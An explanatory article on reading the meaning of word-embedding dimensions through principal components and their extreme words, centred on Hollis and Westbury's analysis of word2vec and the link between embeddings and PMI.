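# Reading the meaning of learned embedding dimensions from principal components and their extreme examples

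## Embeddings, principal components and how their extremes are read

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model uses to represent an input such as a word, a sentence or a song. The numbers act as coordinates, so each input is a point in a space that typically has a few hundred dimensions. Training moves the points until the model does its task well, and inputs that occur in similar contexts tend to end up close together. Nobody decides in advance what each coordinate should measure.

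To find out what an embedding space encodes, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They list the words or inputs at the two ends of each direction, ask what separates them, and name the direction accordingly, for example "pleasantness" or "concreteness". Because a plausible name can be wrong, careful researchers then check it against something measured without the embedding, such as people's ratings of the same words.

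### Raw coordinates

The coordinate axes of an embedding typically have no meaning, as Smilkov, Reif and colleagues noted in *Embedding Projector* (2016). Reading the coordinates one by one would be simpler than using PCA, but that approach suits ordinary data tables, where each column has a meaning from the start, such as a person's age.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a model's behaviour doesn't favour one set of coordinates for its word vectors over another. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that next process those vectors by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The model produces exactly the same outputs, but each coordinate is now a different mixture of the old ones.

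*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that the same freedom exists during training for word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis, three common methods that learn word vectors from the contexts in which words appear. Each method fits a matrix U of context vectors and a matrix V of word vectors, and its training objective depends only on the product UV. For any invertible matrix C, UV equals (UC⁻¹)(CV), so the word vectors CV, paired with the context vectors UC⁻¹, fit the text exactly as well as the original pair. Some choices of C are rotations, which change the axes but preserve all distances and angles, while others stretch the space and change the angles between words.

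Training also starts from random numbers, so two runs of one method on the same corpus produce embeddings with different random orientations, according to *Word Embeddings* (2020). *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) concludes that a single dimension therefore has no fixed interpretation. The problem extends beyond words, as *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar invariance for embeddings of the input variables in a prediction model.

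The argument holds less strictly inside large language models. Many layers apply a function to each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a special status. Even in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, individual coordinates are less arbitrary than theory predicts. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate.

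De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied 12 language models and matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated axis in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and fell slightly, to 0.25, after a random rotation. It fell in all 12 pairs, but the best rotation they could find gave a higher correlation than the models' own axes. They left out the embedding layer, so their result applies to hidden layers and is only weak evidence about plain word vectors.

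### Computing the components

Take n items with vectors x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers. The first step is centring: compute the mean vector m and subtract it from every item, so that the middle of the cloud lies at zero. The second is the covariance matrix,

S = (1/n) × the sum over all items of (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

which is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The third step is to find the unit vectors vₖ and numbers λₖ that satisfy

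S vₖ = λₖ vₖ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S, and they are mutually perpendicular. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive them from the variance of the points along a unit vector a, which is aᵀSa. Maximising this variance while holding the length of a at one leads to Sa = λa, so a is an eigenvector of S and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along a. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore points in the direction of greatest spread, the next one points in the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

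An item's score on component k is its position along that direction:

score = (xᵢ − m) · vₖ

Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the word "loading" for the entries of the eigenvector, whereas *The principals of meaning* (Hollis and Westbury, 2016) uses it for the positions of words, which are scores. The extreme items of a component are those with the highest and lowest scores.

A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. That sum equals the average squared distance of the points from their mean, so a component with 10% explained variance accounts for a tenth of that average. This share depends only on distances, so it can't be used to infer what the component means.

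### Four words by hand

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding puts *splendid* at (3, 3), *awful* at (−3, −3), *table* at (1, −1) and *idea* at (−1, 1). The mean is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. Each coordinate has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between them is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² = 16, which gives 9 and 1. The first component points along (1, 1)/√2 and accounts for 9/10 of the variance, and the second points along (1, −1)/√2 and accounts for the rest.

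| Word | Coordinates | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| splendid | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| awful | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| table | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| idea | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

These eigenvalues come from dividing by n, as *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) does. Many programs divide by n − 1 and would report 12 and 4/3, but the shares would still be 90% and 10%.

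The extremes of the first component are *splendid* and *awful*, which suggests pleasantness. Those of the second are *table* and *idea*, which suggests concreteness. Neither raw coordinate separates the two properties as cleanly. The first, for example, orders the words *splendid*, *table*, *idea*, *awful*, which mixes pleasantness with concreteness.

The four-word example proves nothing, because its positions were invented to make the arithmetic work. Even if a real model had produced them, a reader could have named the component after word length instead of pleasantness, since *splendid* is also longer than *awful*.

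Real shares are also far smaller than 90%. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, ran PCA on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the words of *War and Peace*, counting each word as often as it occurs. The first component explained 7.00% of the variance and the first ten together explained 27.2%. An equal split across 300 components would give each a third of a percent, so the first component still stands well out from the rest, although most of the differences between words lie along other components.

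### From components to names

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the items. The components describe the spread of whatever points go in, so this choice shapes everything after it. When Degli Esposti and Montemurro kept the hundred most frequent words of each text, the first component mostly set words like *the* and *of* against rarer content words. They removed those words to bring topics into view.

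2. Centre the vectors, and perhaps scale them, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Centring is mandatory and scaling optional, as Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues explain in *Principal component analysis* (2023).

3. Compute the components and decide how many to read. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common cut-off, and a subjective one. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, who analysed sentence embeddings of Reddit posts, tried between 5 and 20 components and settled on ten, which covered about 56%.

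4. List the items at the top and bottom of each component. There is no standard number. Goyal and colleagues took thirty posts from each end, while *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* (2026), which applies PCA to text descriptions of brain-imaging tasks, tabulates four.

5. Propose a label, or decline to. The brain-imaging study found a clear contrast on four of its first five components (language tasks against movement tasks on the first, for instance) and left the fourth component without a name.

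6. Check the label against something other than the list that suggested it.

The standard reason to scale columns before PCA is that they come in different units, such as years and dollars, and the column with the largest numbers would otherwise dominate. Embedding coordinates have no such units. Scaling also makes the results depend on the embedding's arbitrary axes. Without it, the components rotate with the embedding and every score stays the same, apart possibly from its sign, but scaling removes this guarantee.

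The four words show how scaling can remove the first component's lead. In their original coordinates both variances are 5, so scaling leaves the 90% share intact. Rotating the same cloud by 45 degrees gives coordinates with variances 9 and 1 and no covariance. Scaling then makes both variances 1, so the two components tie at 50% and no direction stands out. An analyst who scales should at least report whether the reading holds without scaling. Even without scaling, the stretching maps that Carrington and colleagues describe can change which component comes first.

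Explained variance also depends on the items. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had language models play several hundred characters, such as a bard and an auditor, averaged the models' internal activations for each one, and ran PCA on the averages. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among characters. The components of the same space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies.

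The Embedding Projector, an interactive tool by Smilkov and colleagues, makes a first look easy. It computes the top ten principal components, plots any two or three of them, and lets users define their own axis from two text searches.

### Which end is up, and which items are extreme

If v solves the eigenvector equation, so does −v. The sign of a component is therefore arbitrary, and two programs can return the same component with its ends exchanged. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), which lists top and bottom words for several models, warns that the split into "positive" and "negative" words is therefore random. The most abstract words may score highest on a component named "concreteness". Greenacre and colleagues let the analyst flip any component that is easier to interpret the other way up. Degli Esposti and Montemurro counted only visits to the upper end,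 so they needed a convention and turned each eigenvector to make its largest entry positive. This makes the result reproducible but does not make the upper end any more natural.

The list of extremes also depends on how the analyst ranks the items. An item's score is its projection onto the component, which is the length of its centred vector multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the component. Ranking by cosine similarity ignores the length. If we add *great* at (5, 2) and *nice* at (1, 1) to the four-word example and keep its first axis fixed, *great* ranks above *nice* by projection (4.95 against 1.41). *Nice* ranks higher by cosine (1 against 0.92) because it lies exactly on the axis, even though it is close to the centre.

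Keeping or discarding vector length can change how words rank. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) attributes the low cosines of frequent words to their longer vectors, so ranking by cosine can place common words lower and rarer ones higher. Cosine does not remove the influence of frequency, however. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) varied the frequency of artificial words and found that the direction of their vectors changed as well as the length.

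Lu and colleagues rank characters by cosine, while Goyal and colleagues rank posts by their dot product with the component, using a formula that doesn't subtract the mean. Leaving out the mean doesn't affect the order of the posts, since it shifts every score by the same amount, but it could change a ranking by cosine because the angles depend on where the centre is.

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) distinguishes a component's "extreme-words", which have the highest and lowest values on it, from its "strong-words", which have a larger absolute value on it than on any other component. A word can have one of the highest values on a component and still have a larger absolute value on another, so a label based on extreme-words may rest on words whose most prominent feature is something else.

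### What a label can claim

Someone who names a component "pleasantness" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the label describes the listed items, for example that the words at one end are pleasant and those at the other are not. Anyone can check this by reading the list or, better, by asking people who have not seen the proposed label. In *War and Peace*, the second component has *regiment*, *infantry* and *cavalry* at one end and *really*, *yourself* and *feel* at the other. "Military against personal talk" is a fair description of those words, even if it does not fit the words in between.

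A stronger claim is that the label describes a direction across the whole space. If so, scores should track the property in the middle of the range as well as at the ends, and for items not used in the analysis. Lists of extreme examples cannot establish this. Hollis and Westbury, who ordered more than twelve thousand words along word2vec components, warn that a handful of words is weak evidence for an interpretation, though it can support one that already has other evidence.

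Goyal and colleagues named their first component from sixty posts, with broad invitations to discussion at one end and narrow requests for help at the other. They then estimated, from a pool of about 813,000 candidate posts, that each standard deviation along the component raises a post's odds of a high score by about 43%. This estimate is about a post's position on the component, and it applies to "discussion-generating" posts only if the label also fits the many posts that nobody read.

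Lu and colleagues tested their interpretation of a component on a new example. Their first component had characters such as *ghost* and *bard* at one end and *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other, and they took it to measure closeness to the model's default assistant persona. They then projected the default persona, which had not been among the characters, onto the first ten components. It fell almost at the edge of the range on the first component and well inside the range on the other nine. One new point is limited evidence, but it could have fallen elsewhere and contradicted their interpretation.

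The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that its later computation depends on where an input lies along it. Even a perfect correlation between scores and human ratings would not show this, because a vector can contain information that no later step uses. The evidence has to come from intervention. Lu and colleagues, for example, added a vector close to their first component to the activations of running models. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. The claim does not apply to the four words above, because that example involves no model.

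## A full reading: the first eight components of word2vec

The search for a few main dimensions of meaning is older than word embeddings. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1967, first published 1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum describe the semantic differential, a technique in which people rate a word on a series of scales between opposite adjectives, such as *dirty–clean*, *good–bad* and *big–small*. Osgood and his co-workers then ran a factor analysis on the ratings, a method related to PCA and used to find a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations among many scales.

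Three factors kept appearing: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Psychologists now usually call them valence, dominance and arousal. Hollis and Westbury, who summarise this work, report that the same factors emerged from ratings of paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. They also recur across many countries, as Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline note in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025). Studies found other factors too, though these were often harder to interpret. The main three were not always independent. For example, political concepts rated as good also tended to be rated as strong and active.

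A questionnaire can only reveal dimensions that its scales cover. An embedding learned from text doesn't depend on a preset list of scales, so it offers a separate way to look for dimensions. Hollis and Westbury wanted to know whether word2vec arranges words along the dimensions Osgood found, and predicted that valence, arousal and dominance would appear among the early components.

### The words, the variables and the labelling rule

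Hollis and Westbury used vectors of 300 numbers that Google had trained on part of its news corpus. The training method was skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts the surrounding words from a given word. They analysed 12,344 words that appear in published norms, with eight variables for each word:

- five human ratings: valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness, and age of acquisition (the age at which people think they learned the word)
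- three properties of the word itself: the logarithm of its frequency, its length, and its orthographic neighbourhood size, which is the number of other words one can make by changing a single letter

They also fixed a rule for handing out labels. A dimension gets the label *x* only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It correlates more strongly with *x* than any other dimension does.
2. It correlates more strongly with *x* than with any other variable.

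The differences also had to be statistically reliable. The rule allows a dimension to correlate with several variables at once, because Osgood had found that dimensions of meaning can be correlated with each other.

This is much stricter than reading a word list and picking a name. But a dimension can still get a label from a modest correlation if the competing correlations are weaker. The rule can also only assign names from the list of variables, so even a component that cleanly separated foods from everything else would go unlabelled.

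### Raw coordinates against components

Hollis and Westbury first applied the rule to the 300 raw coordinates, then ran PCA and applied the rule again to the component scores. The table shows how many dimensions, out of 300, correlated reliably with each variable.

| Variable | Raw coordinates | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 238 (79%) | 23 (8%) |
| Valence | 208 (69%) | 38 (13%) |
| Dominance | 187 (62%) | 35 (12%) |
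| Age of acquisition | 181 (60%) | 73 (24%) |
| Arousal | 175 (58%) | 37 (12%) |
| Length | 155 (52%) | 40 (13%) |
| Log frequency | 149 (50%) | 99 (33%) |
| Neighbourhood size | 147 (49%) | 37 (12%) |

"Reliably" is a weak standard here, since with this many words a correlation of about .04 can pass. Still, chance can't explain the counts. When the 300 numbers within each word's vector were shuffled and the whole analysis was repeated, one of the 2,400 tests passed for the raw coordinates and four passed for the components.

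The strongest correlation for any raw coordinate was .39, between concreteness and coordinate 80. That was enough to label the coordinate under the rule, but five other coordinates also correlated with concreteness at more than .30. Hollis and Westbury sensibly concluded that the raw coordinates do not organise words by any of the variables they studied. Among the components, one correlates with concreteness clearly more strongly than the rest, at .64.

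PCA concentrated the information about each variable in fewer dimensions without adding any, since the 300 components together contain the same information as the 300 coordinates. Frequency was the least concentrated variable and still correlates with a third of the components.

Hollis and Westbury scaled the coordinates before the PCA and reported only that analysis. Scaled results depend on the embedding's arbitrary axes, so the order of the components might differ without scaling, and perhaps some of the labels would too.

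### How many dimensions there are

The first 254 components cover 95% of the variance. If all 300 had equal variance, it would take 285. In each of a hundred shuffles of the data, it took 280, presumably because chance gives some directions slightly more variance. So the word2vec coordinates are only slightly more correlated than shuffled ones, and any reading of the first eight components leaves out most of the space.

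This seems to clash with Osgood's three factors, and with what Kozlowski and colleagues found in large language models. They built 28 axes in the models' embedding matrices, each from ten pairs of opposites such as *kind* and *cruel*, and measured the positions of 301 words on every axis. These positions correlated with human ratings at .3 to .7. When they ran PCA on the positions, three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance and resembled Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity.

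The two results are compatible because the PCAs had different inputs. Hollis and Westbury included everything that distinguishes one word's vector from another's. Kozlowski and colleagues used 28 numbers per word, all about connotation, and many of these overlap. For example, people tend to call the same things soft and kind. A few dimensions may well cover most of what such scales measure, while an embedding also has to encode which words concern food, ships or surgery. The choice of words also affects the result. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design with 32 axes and 360 words, but also applies PCA to the axis vectors themselves, which gives a second result that does not depend on which words are projected.

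### The labelled components

Five of the first eight components received a label. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation that Hollis and Westbury report. PC1 is the first component, and so on.

| Component | Concreteness | Valence | Dominance | Arousal | Age of acquisition | Length | Log frequency | Neighbourhood size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | .39 | .02 | .09 | .03 | .12 | .19 | .42 | .09 |
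| PC2 | .64 | .21 | .14 | .27 | .12 | .07 | .08 | .05 |
| PC3 | .03 | .14 | .15 | .10 | .17 | .23 | .07 | .18 |
| PC4 | .28 | .08 | .12 | .03 | .36 | .35 | .00 | .27 |
| PC5 | .11 | .50 | .36 | .05 | .00 | .09 | .03 | .10 |
| PC6 | .06 | .05 | .02 | .09 | .07 | .03 | .03 | .06 |
| PC7 | .08 | .33 | .38 | .15 | .08 | .07 | .12 | .05 |
| PC8 | .04 | .00 | .00 | .02 | .10 | .04 | .08 | .01 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other explains. Even the strongest correlation in the table, .64, explains only 41% of the variance.

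Hollis and Westbury label PC2 *concreteness*. The five highest-scoring words are *cynical*, *pathetic*, *arrogant*, *laughable* and *clueless*, and the five lowest are *rotor*, *compressor*, *duct*, *infuser* and *tubing*. Their concreteness ratings average 1.9 and 4.15 out of 5, respectively. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the abstract words could equally have scored lowest. Someone who saw the lists without the ratings might prefer the name "insults versus machine parts", and Hollis and Westbury note that one end holds emotionally loaded judgements of people and the other holds neutral objects. The correlation with concreteness favours their label because it covers all 12,344 words.

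PC5 is *valence* (.50). The top words are *picturesque*, *splendid*, *magnificent*, *sparkling* and *vibrant*. The bottom words are *harmful* and four anatomical words, including *rectal* and *sphincter*. The top words have an average valence rating of 6.5 and the bottom words 3.4, so the label holds for the extremes, but few people would choose those anatomical words as the most unpleasant in English.

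*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses regression to fit a direction directly to valence ratings of up to 13,915 words in a GloVe embedding, reaching a correlation of .73. The pleasant end of this direction, with *stunning*, *wonderful* and *exquisite*, looks much like that of PC5, but the unpleasant end, with *accusations*, *violent*, *disgusting* and *heinous*, looks quite different. Some of this difference may come from the embeddings rather than the method, but PC5 probably runs near the direction of valence without coinciding with it.

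The label *dominance* for PC7 (.38) is less well supported. One end has *barren*, *hellish*, *desolate*, *horrific* and *desolation*, and the other has *communicator*, *articulate*, *conversationalist*, *compliment* and *conversational*. Hollis and Westbury interpret the first end as lacking control and the second as having it, and the dominance ratings average 2.7 and 6.3. But valence correlates with PC7 almost as strongly (.33), and dominance correlates almost as strongly with PC5 (.36). Both components mix valence and dominance, and each gets its label by a fairly narrow margin.

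Component scores are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations in a column of the table add up to the share of variance in that rating that the eight components explain together. For valence the total is about .43, against .25 for PC5 alone. For concreteness it is about .66, against .41 for PC2 alone. Several components would therefore estimate either rating from the embedding much better than the one labeled for it.

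No component corresponds mainly to arousal. Its strongest correlation is .27, with PC2, which correlates much more strongly with concreteness. Hollis and Westbury point out that people disagree a lot about arousal. When the raters are split into two halves, the average ratings correlate at only .69, compared with .91 for valence. They suspect that the concept itself is poorly specified. Disagreement among raters can't be the whole explanation, though, because the GloVe regression recovers arousal with a correlation of .58. The regression needed 80 dimensions for arousal and only 18 for valence, so the information about arousal was spread across many more dimensions.

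PC4 correlated about equally with age of acquisition (.36) and length (.35), so neither variable could supply its label under the rule. Hollis and Westbury reasoned that long words and words learned late tend to have more specific meanings. They multiplied the two variables, found that the product correlated with PC4 at .43, and labeled the component *specificity of meaning*.

The extreme words are *intracranial*, *temporal*, *physiological*, *pathological* and *bodily* at one end and *clobber*, *grab*, *hang*, *hightail* and *unload* at the other. "Technical against colloquial" describes them well, as the authors say, but so does "adjectives against verbs". The .43 is good evidence that PC4 has to do with long, late-learned words, but much weaker evidence about specificity, which nobody had rated. The authors also devised the measure after seeing what PC4 correlated with.

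### What the first component measures

Under the rule, PC1 is *word frequency*, with a correlation of .42. Concreteness correlates almost as strongly, at .39. The five highest-scoring words are *implement*, *evaluate*, *finalize*, *strengthen* and *expedite*, and the five lowest are *cherub*, *puss*, *wienie*, *hussy* and *senorita*.

The words in the first group are more frequent on average, but hardly anyone would infer from these lists that the component is related to frequency. *Finalize* and *expedite* are far from the most common words in English. If the component simply ordered words by frequency, we would expect words like *time* and *people* at the top.

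Hollis and Westbury noticed the mismatch and offered two other readings. The first is that the component resembles *dynamism*, a blend of activity and potency that Osgood's group sometimes found, because the high-scoring words describe a sustained use of power and the low-scoring ones tend to name things that others act on. The second is that it might reflect gender, because the low end also leans towards women. They note that both could be true, since ordinary discourse often treats men as those who act and women as objects.

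Looking at twenty words from each end did not show which reading is correct. The top list added *consolidate*, *prioritize* and *accelerate*, and the bottom list added *minx*, *wench*, *sweetie*, *fatso* and *dude*. *Dude* fits the gender reading poorly. The top words are also verbs from business and government news, whereas the bottom words are informal nouns, so part of speech or formality would explain the lists equally well.

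The correlation with frequency is still real, and it surprised Hollis and Westbury because skip-gram never receives frequency as an input. They propose that meaning explains the correlation, since people discuss some topics more than others and so use the words for those topics more often. They even suggest that the well-known effect of word frequency on reading speed may be a side effect of meaning.

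Some of PC1's correlation with frequency may simply come from training rather than from what the words mean. A frequent word takes part in more training steps, and the experiments with artificial words showed that frequency alone can change the direction of a word's vector.

This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that the skip-gram model organises meaning primarily by affect, or emotional connotation. The labels alone don't support "primarily", since PC5 is labelled valence, PC7 is labelled dominance, and none of the eight is labelled arousal. Hollis and Westbury reach their conclusion by arguing that concreteness ratings are themselves partly affective, which would make PC2 partly affective, along with PC1 and PC4, which correlate with concreteness. PC2's correlations with arousal, valence and dominance (.27, .21 and .14) give this argument some support. The same correlations for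 PC1 are only .03, .02 and .09, so the affect ratings provide little evidence that PC1 is affective.

The order of components also varies between embeddings. *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* describes a map of English words whose first component runs from good to bad and whose second runs from calming to exciting. *Serenity* scores 0.59 on the first (fairly good) and −1.08 on the second (very calm). This map is much closer to Osgood's picture than word2vec is. The rank of valence seems to depend on how one builds the map, so it is risky to treat that rank as a fact about language or the mind.

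### Components without a label

PC3 and PC6 have no label, although their word lists are among the most readable in the study. The top words on PC3 are *compress*, *glide*, *add*, *soak* and *flatten*, and the bottom words are *servant*, *businessman*, *policeman*, *lawyer* and *journalist*. Hollis and Westbury suggest a contrast between actions and actors, or "agency". For PC6, they suggest edibility, with *mango*, *herbs*, *buckwheat*, *honey* and *edible* at one end and *throttle*, *footwork*, *microphone*, *forearm* and *teammate* at the other.

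None of the eight variables correlates with PC6 at more than .09. This is only weak evidence against the edibility reading, because none of the variables relates to food, but it leaves the word lists as the only support for that reading. The lower list is also hard to interpret. Its words refer to inedible things, but so do most words, and three of the five could easily appear in a sports report.

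Hollis and Westbury follow their own warning about short word lists here. They use the extreme words to support the labels of PC2, PC4, PC5 and PC7, which already had other evidence, but treat dynamism, gender, agency and edibility only as ideas for further research. This is partly because a few words from the ends of such a long list may show an exaggerated form of what the component measures. The distinction seems right, although PC4's place in the first group is questionable, given how its measure came about.

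They could find no theme in PC18. Its high-scoring words include *aura*, *excitement*, *copycat*, *spotlight* and *exposure*, and its low-scoring words include *march*, *outboard*, *axle*, *gallant* and *monsieur*.

PC24 failed in another way. One end has words about groups and crime, such as *gang*, *militia*, *uniform* and *bandana*, and the other has words about luxury and water, such as *lavish*, *yacht* and *lagoon*. Each end makes sense by itself, but it is hard to think of a single quality that increases or decreases from *gang* to *lagoon*.

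### Word association and reading times

If the components reflect something about human language, they should help predict what people do with words. Hollis and Westbury tested this with word association, where people see a cue word and answer with another word. They had 56,344 cue-answer pairs and the strength of each association.

The cosine similarity of two words' vectors correlated at .27 with the strength of their association. When the predictor was instead the difference between the two words' scores on a single component, early components predicted association better than late ones, with a nearly steady decline from first to last. All 300 components together reached only .30. Some of the shortfall has little to do with the embedding, because people also answer with rhymes (*car* and *bar*) or film titles (*basic* and *instinct*), and the norms contain only pairs that somebody had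 associated.

Reading times gave a stronger result. In a lexical decision task, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. In a naming task, they read a word aloud. Hollis and Westbury fitted regressions that predicted these times from the component scores, using half of the words, and tested them on the other half. The components accounted for 29% of the variance in American lexical decision times, 25% in American naming times and 33% in British lexical decision times.

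Much of this overlaps with simpler measures. Frequency, length and neighbourhood size alone account for 45%, 37% and 41%. Adding a single predictor built from the components raised these figures by three to six percentage points. Once the model also included the five human ratings, the gain fell to less than one point for both American measures and 2.4 points for the British one. These gains were estimated on all the words together, after dozens of components had been fitted to the same reading times, so some of the smallest may reflect overfitting.

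A component can evidently matter to behaviour even when it is hard to name. When Hollis and Westbury searched for the five most useful components for each task, only PC18 and PC35 were selected every time. PC35 has a mix of medical and threatening words at one end and words loosely related to gender at the other. Hollis and Westbury could not interpret PC18, but it correlated with reading times at between .08 and .12, about as strongly as the established affective ratings do.

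### Measures made from the word lists

The 2016 study left several plausible readings untested. Westbury, Yang and Anderson (2024) tested readings of this kind in *The principal components of meaning, revisited*. They inspected the components of a larger word embedding, built measures from what they saw, and checked statistically how well those measures predicted the component scores. They then tried the measures on two more embeddings, trained on different text.

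Several measures predicted the early components strongly:

- verbs associated with the first and second person
- the personal relevance of abstract and concrete words
- affect terms
- names of places and people

The predictors for the "lowest magnitude" components, presumably the lowest-numbered ones, also worked well in the other embeddings, including some built by a different method. This is better evidence than a word list because, although the ideas behind the predictors came from inspection, they could have failed in embeddings that weren't used to form them.

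In 2016 the labels for the early components were frequency, concreteness, specificity, valence and dominance. The newer list still includes affect, but most of its other entries concern people, places and who is speaking to whom. The choice of words probably explains some of the change, since norms made for rating ordinary vocabulary contain few proper names, and a component can't separate names from other words if the analysis includes hardly any names.

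Westbury and colleagues see their categories as consistent with Wittgenstein's argument that social interaction grounds the meaning of language. That may be so, but at least some of the categories have a simpler explanation. Names and verbs occur in different grammatical contexts, so any method that learns from surrounding words will tend to separate them.

Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, describes a measure of self-relevance, which is how strongly a word is associated with the word *I*, and cites earlier work in which it strongly predicted the early components. If this measure comes from counting which words occur together, it draws on the same kind of evidence that trains the embedding, so its agreement with the components is less convincing than agreement with human ratings would be.

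In the same paper, one reading failed on new words. Westbury ran PCA on the 150,000 most frequent words in the Google News vectors and tested whether the components could predict people's ratings of how alive things are. Individually, 92 of the 300 components were related to the ratings. A model with the four best remaining components (PC30, PC138, PC225 and PC248) accounted for 12.5% of the variance in ratings for the 598 words used to build it. Its predictions for the other 598 words correlated with the ratings at −.02.

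A second model in the paper casts doubt on Westbury's conclusion that patterns of word use do not strongly encode being alive. It used the similarity of each word's vector to the vectors for category names such as *animal*, *insect* and *plant*, and accounted for 23.7% of the variance in the held-out words. Those similarities come from the same vectors as the components, so the embedding does contain information about what is alive that the four components in the first model did not capture.

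## Why leading components often carry meaning

PCA selects directions only by their variance, not by whether people can name them, yet several of the leading word2vec components could be named at least roughly. This is because training makes word embeddings of this kind roughly a compressed table of which words occur near which others, and their leading components follow the strongest patterns in that table. A topic or a broad category makes a strong pattern because it affects many words at once.

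### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word on its own.

Suppose a small corpus contains 10,000 such pairs. *Coffee* is the first word in 100 of them and *cup* is the second word in 200. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect them together in 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 pairs. If they occur together in 20, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is ln 10, or 2.30. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as we would expect by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

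Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec approximates a table of these values. For every real pair of a word and a context word, skip-gram training also draws k random context words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product is high for real pairs and low for random ones. For a single pair with dot product x, the quantity to maximise is

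(observed count) × log σ(x) + k × (count expected by chance) × log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Setting the derivative to zero gives x = PMI − log k. With k = 5, the best dot product for *coffee* and *cup* is 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.

The table of all these dot products is the matrix of word vectors multiplied by the matrix of context vectors. Training therefore factorises the PMI table, minus a constant, into two much narrower matrices.

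The result assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which would take a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg used 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. With k = 1, word2vec missed the best possible value of the objective by 29.4% at 500 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. The fit can only be approximate when there are too few dimensions, and the objective penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones. The principal components depend on which approximation training finds, which the 2014 result does not establish.

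### The target matrix and its eigenvectors

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a close relative of word2vec. It replaces word2vec's loss, the error that training minimises, with an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small. A real pair with dot product x contributes x²/4 − x to this loss, and a random pair contributes x²/4 + x. The approximation is called "quartic" because x² contains products of four vector entries.

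Real pairs of i and j have weight P(i, j) and random ones have weight P(i)P(j). Minimising the total for one pair of words gives a new target for its dot product:

M*ᵢⱼ = [ P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ] / [ ½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)) ]

This is the difference between the actual probability and the chance probability, divided by their average. The table compares it with PMI for two words that would co-occur twice by chance.

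| Observed count | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

M* and PMI are nearly equal when two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but M* always stays between −2 and 2. PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, so a least-squares fit to the PMI table uses too much of its capacity on those pairs.

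The theorem needs one more simplification, which is to weight the word pairs so that an error on any pair costs the same. The loss then becomes, apart from constants, the sum over all pairs of

(wᵢ · wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the vector of word i. A standard result in linear algebra gives the best solution in d dimensions. Take the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, and give word i the coordinate √λₖ × vₖ(i) on axis k. Rotating all the vectors together fits equally well, but PCA undoes the rotation. The principal directions of the embedding therefore correspond to the top eigenvectors of M*, and the eigenvalues determine the spread along them.

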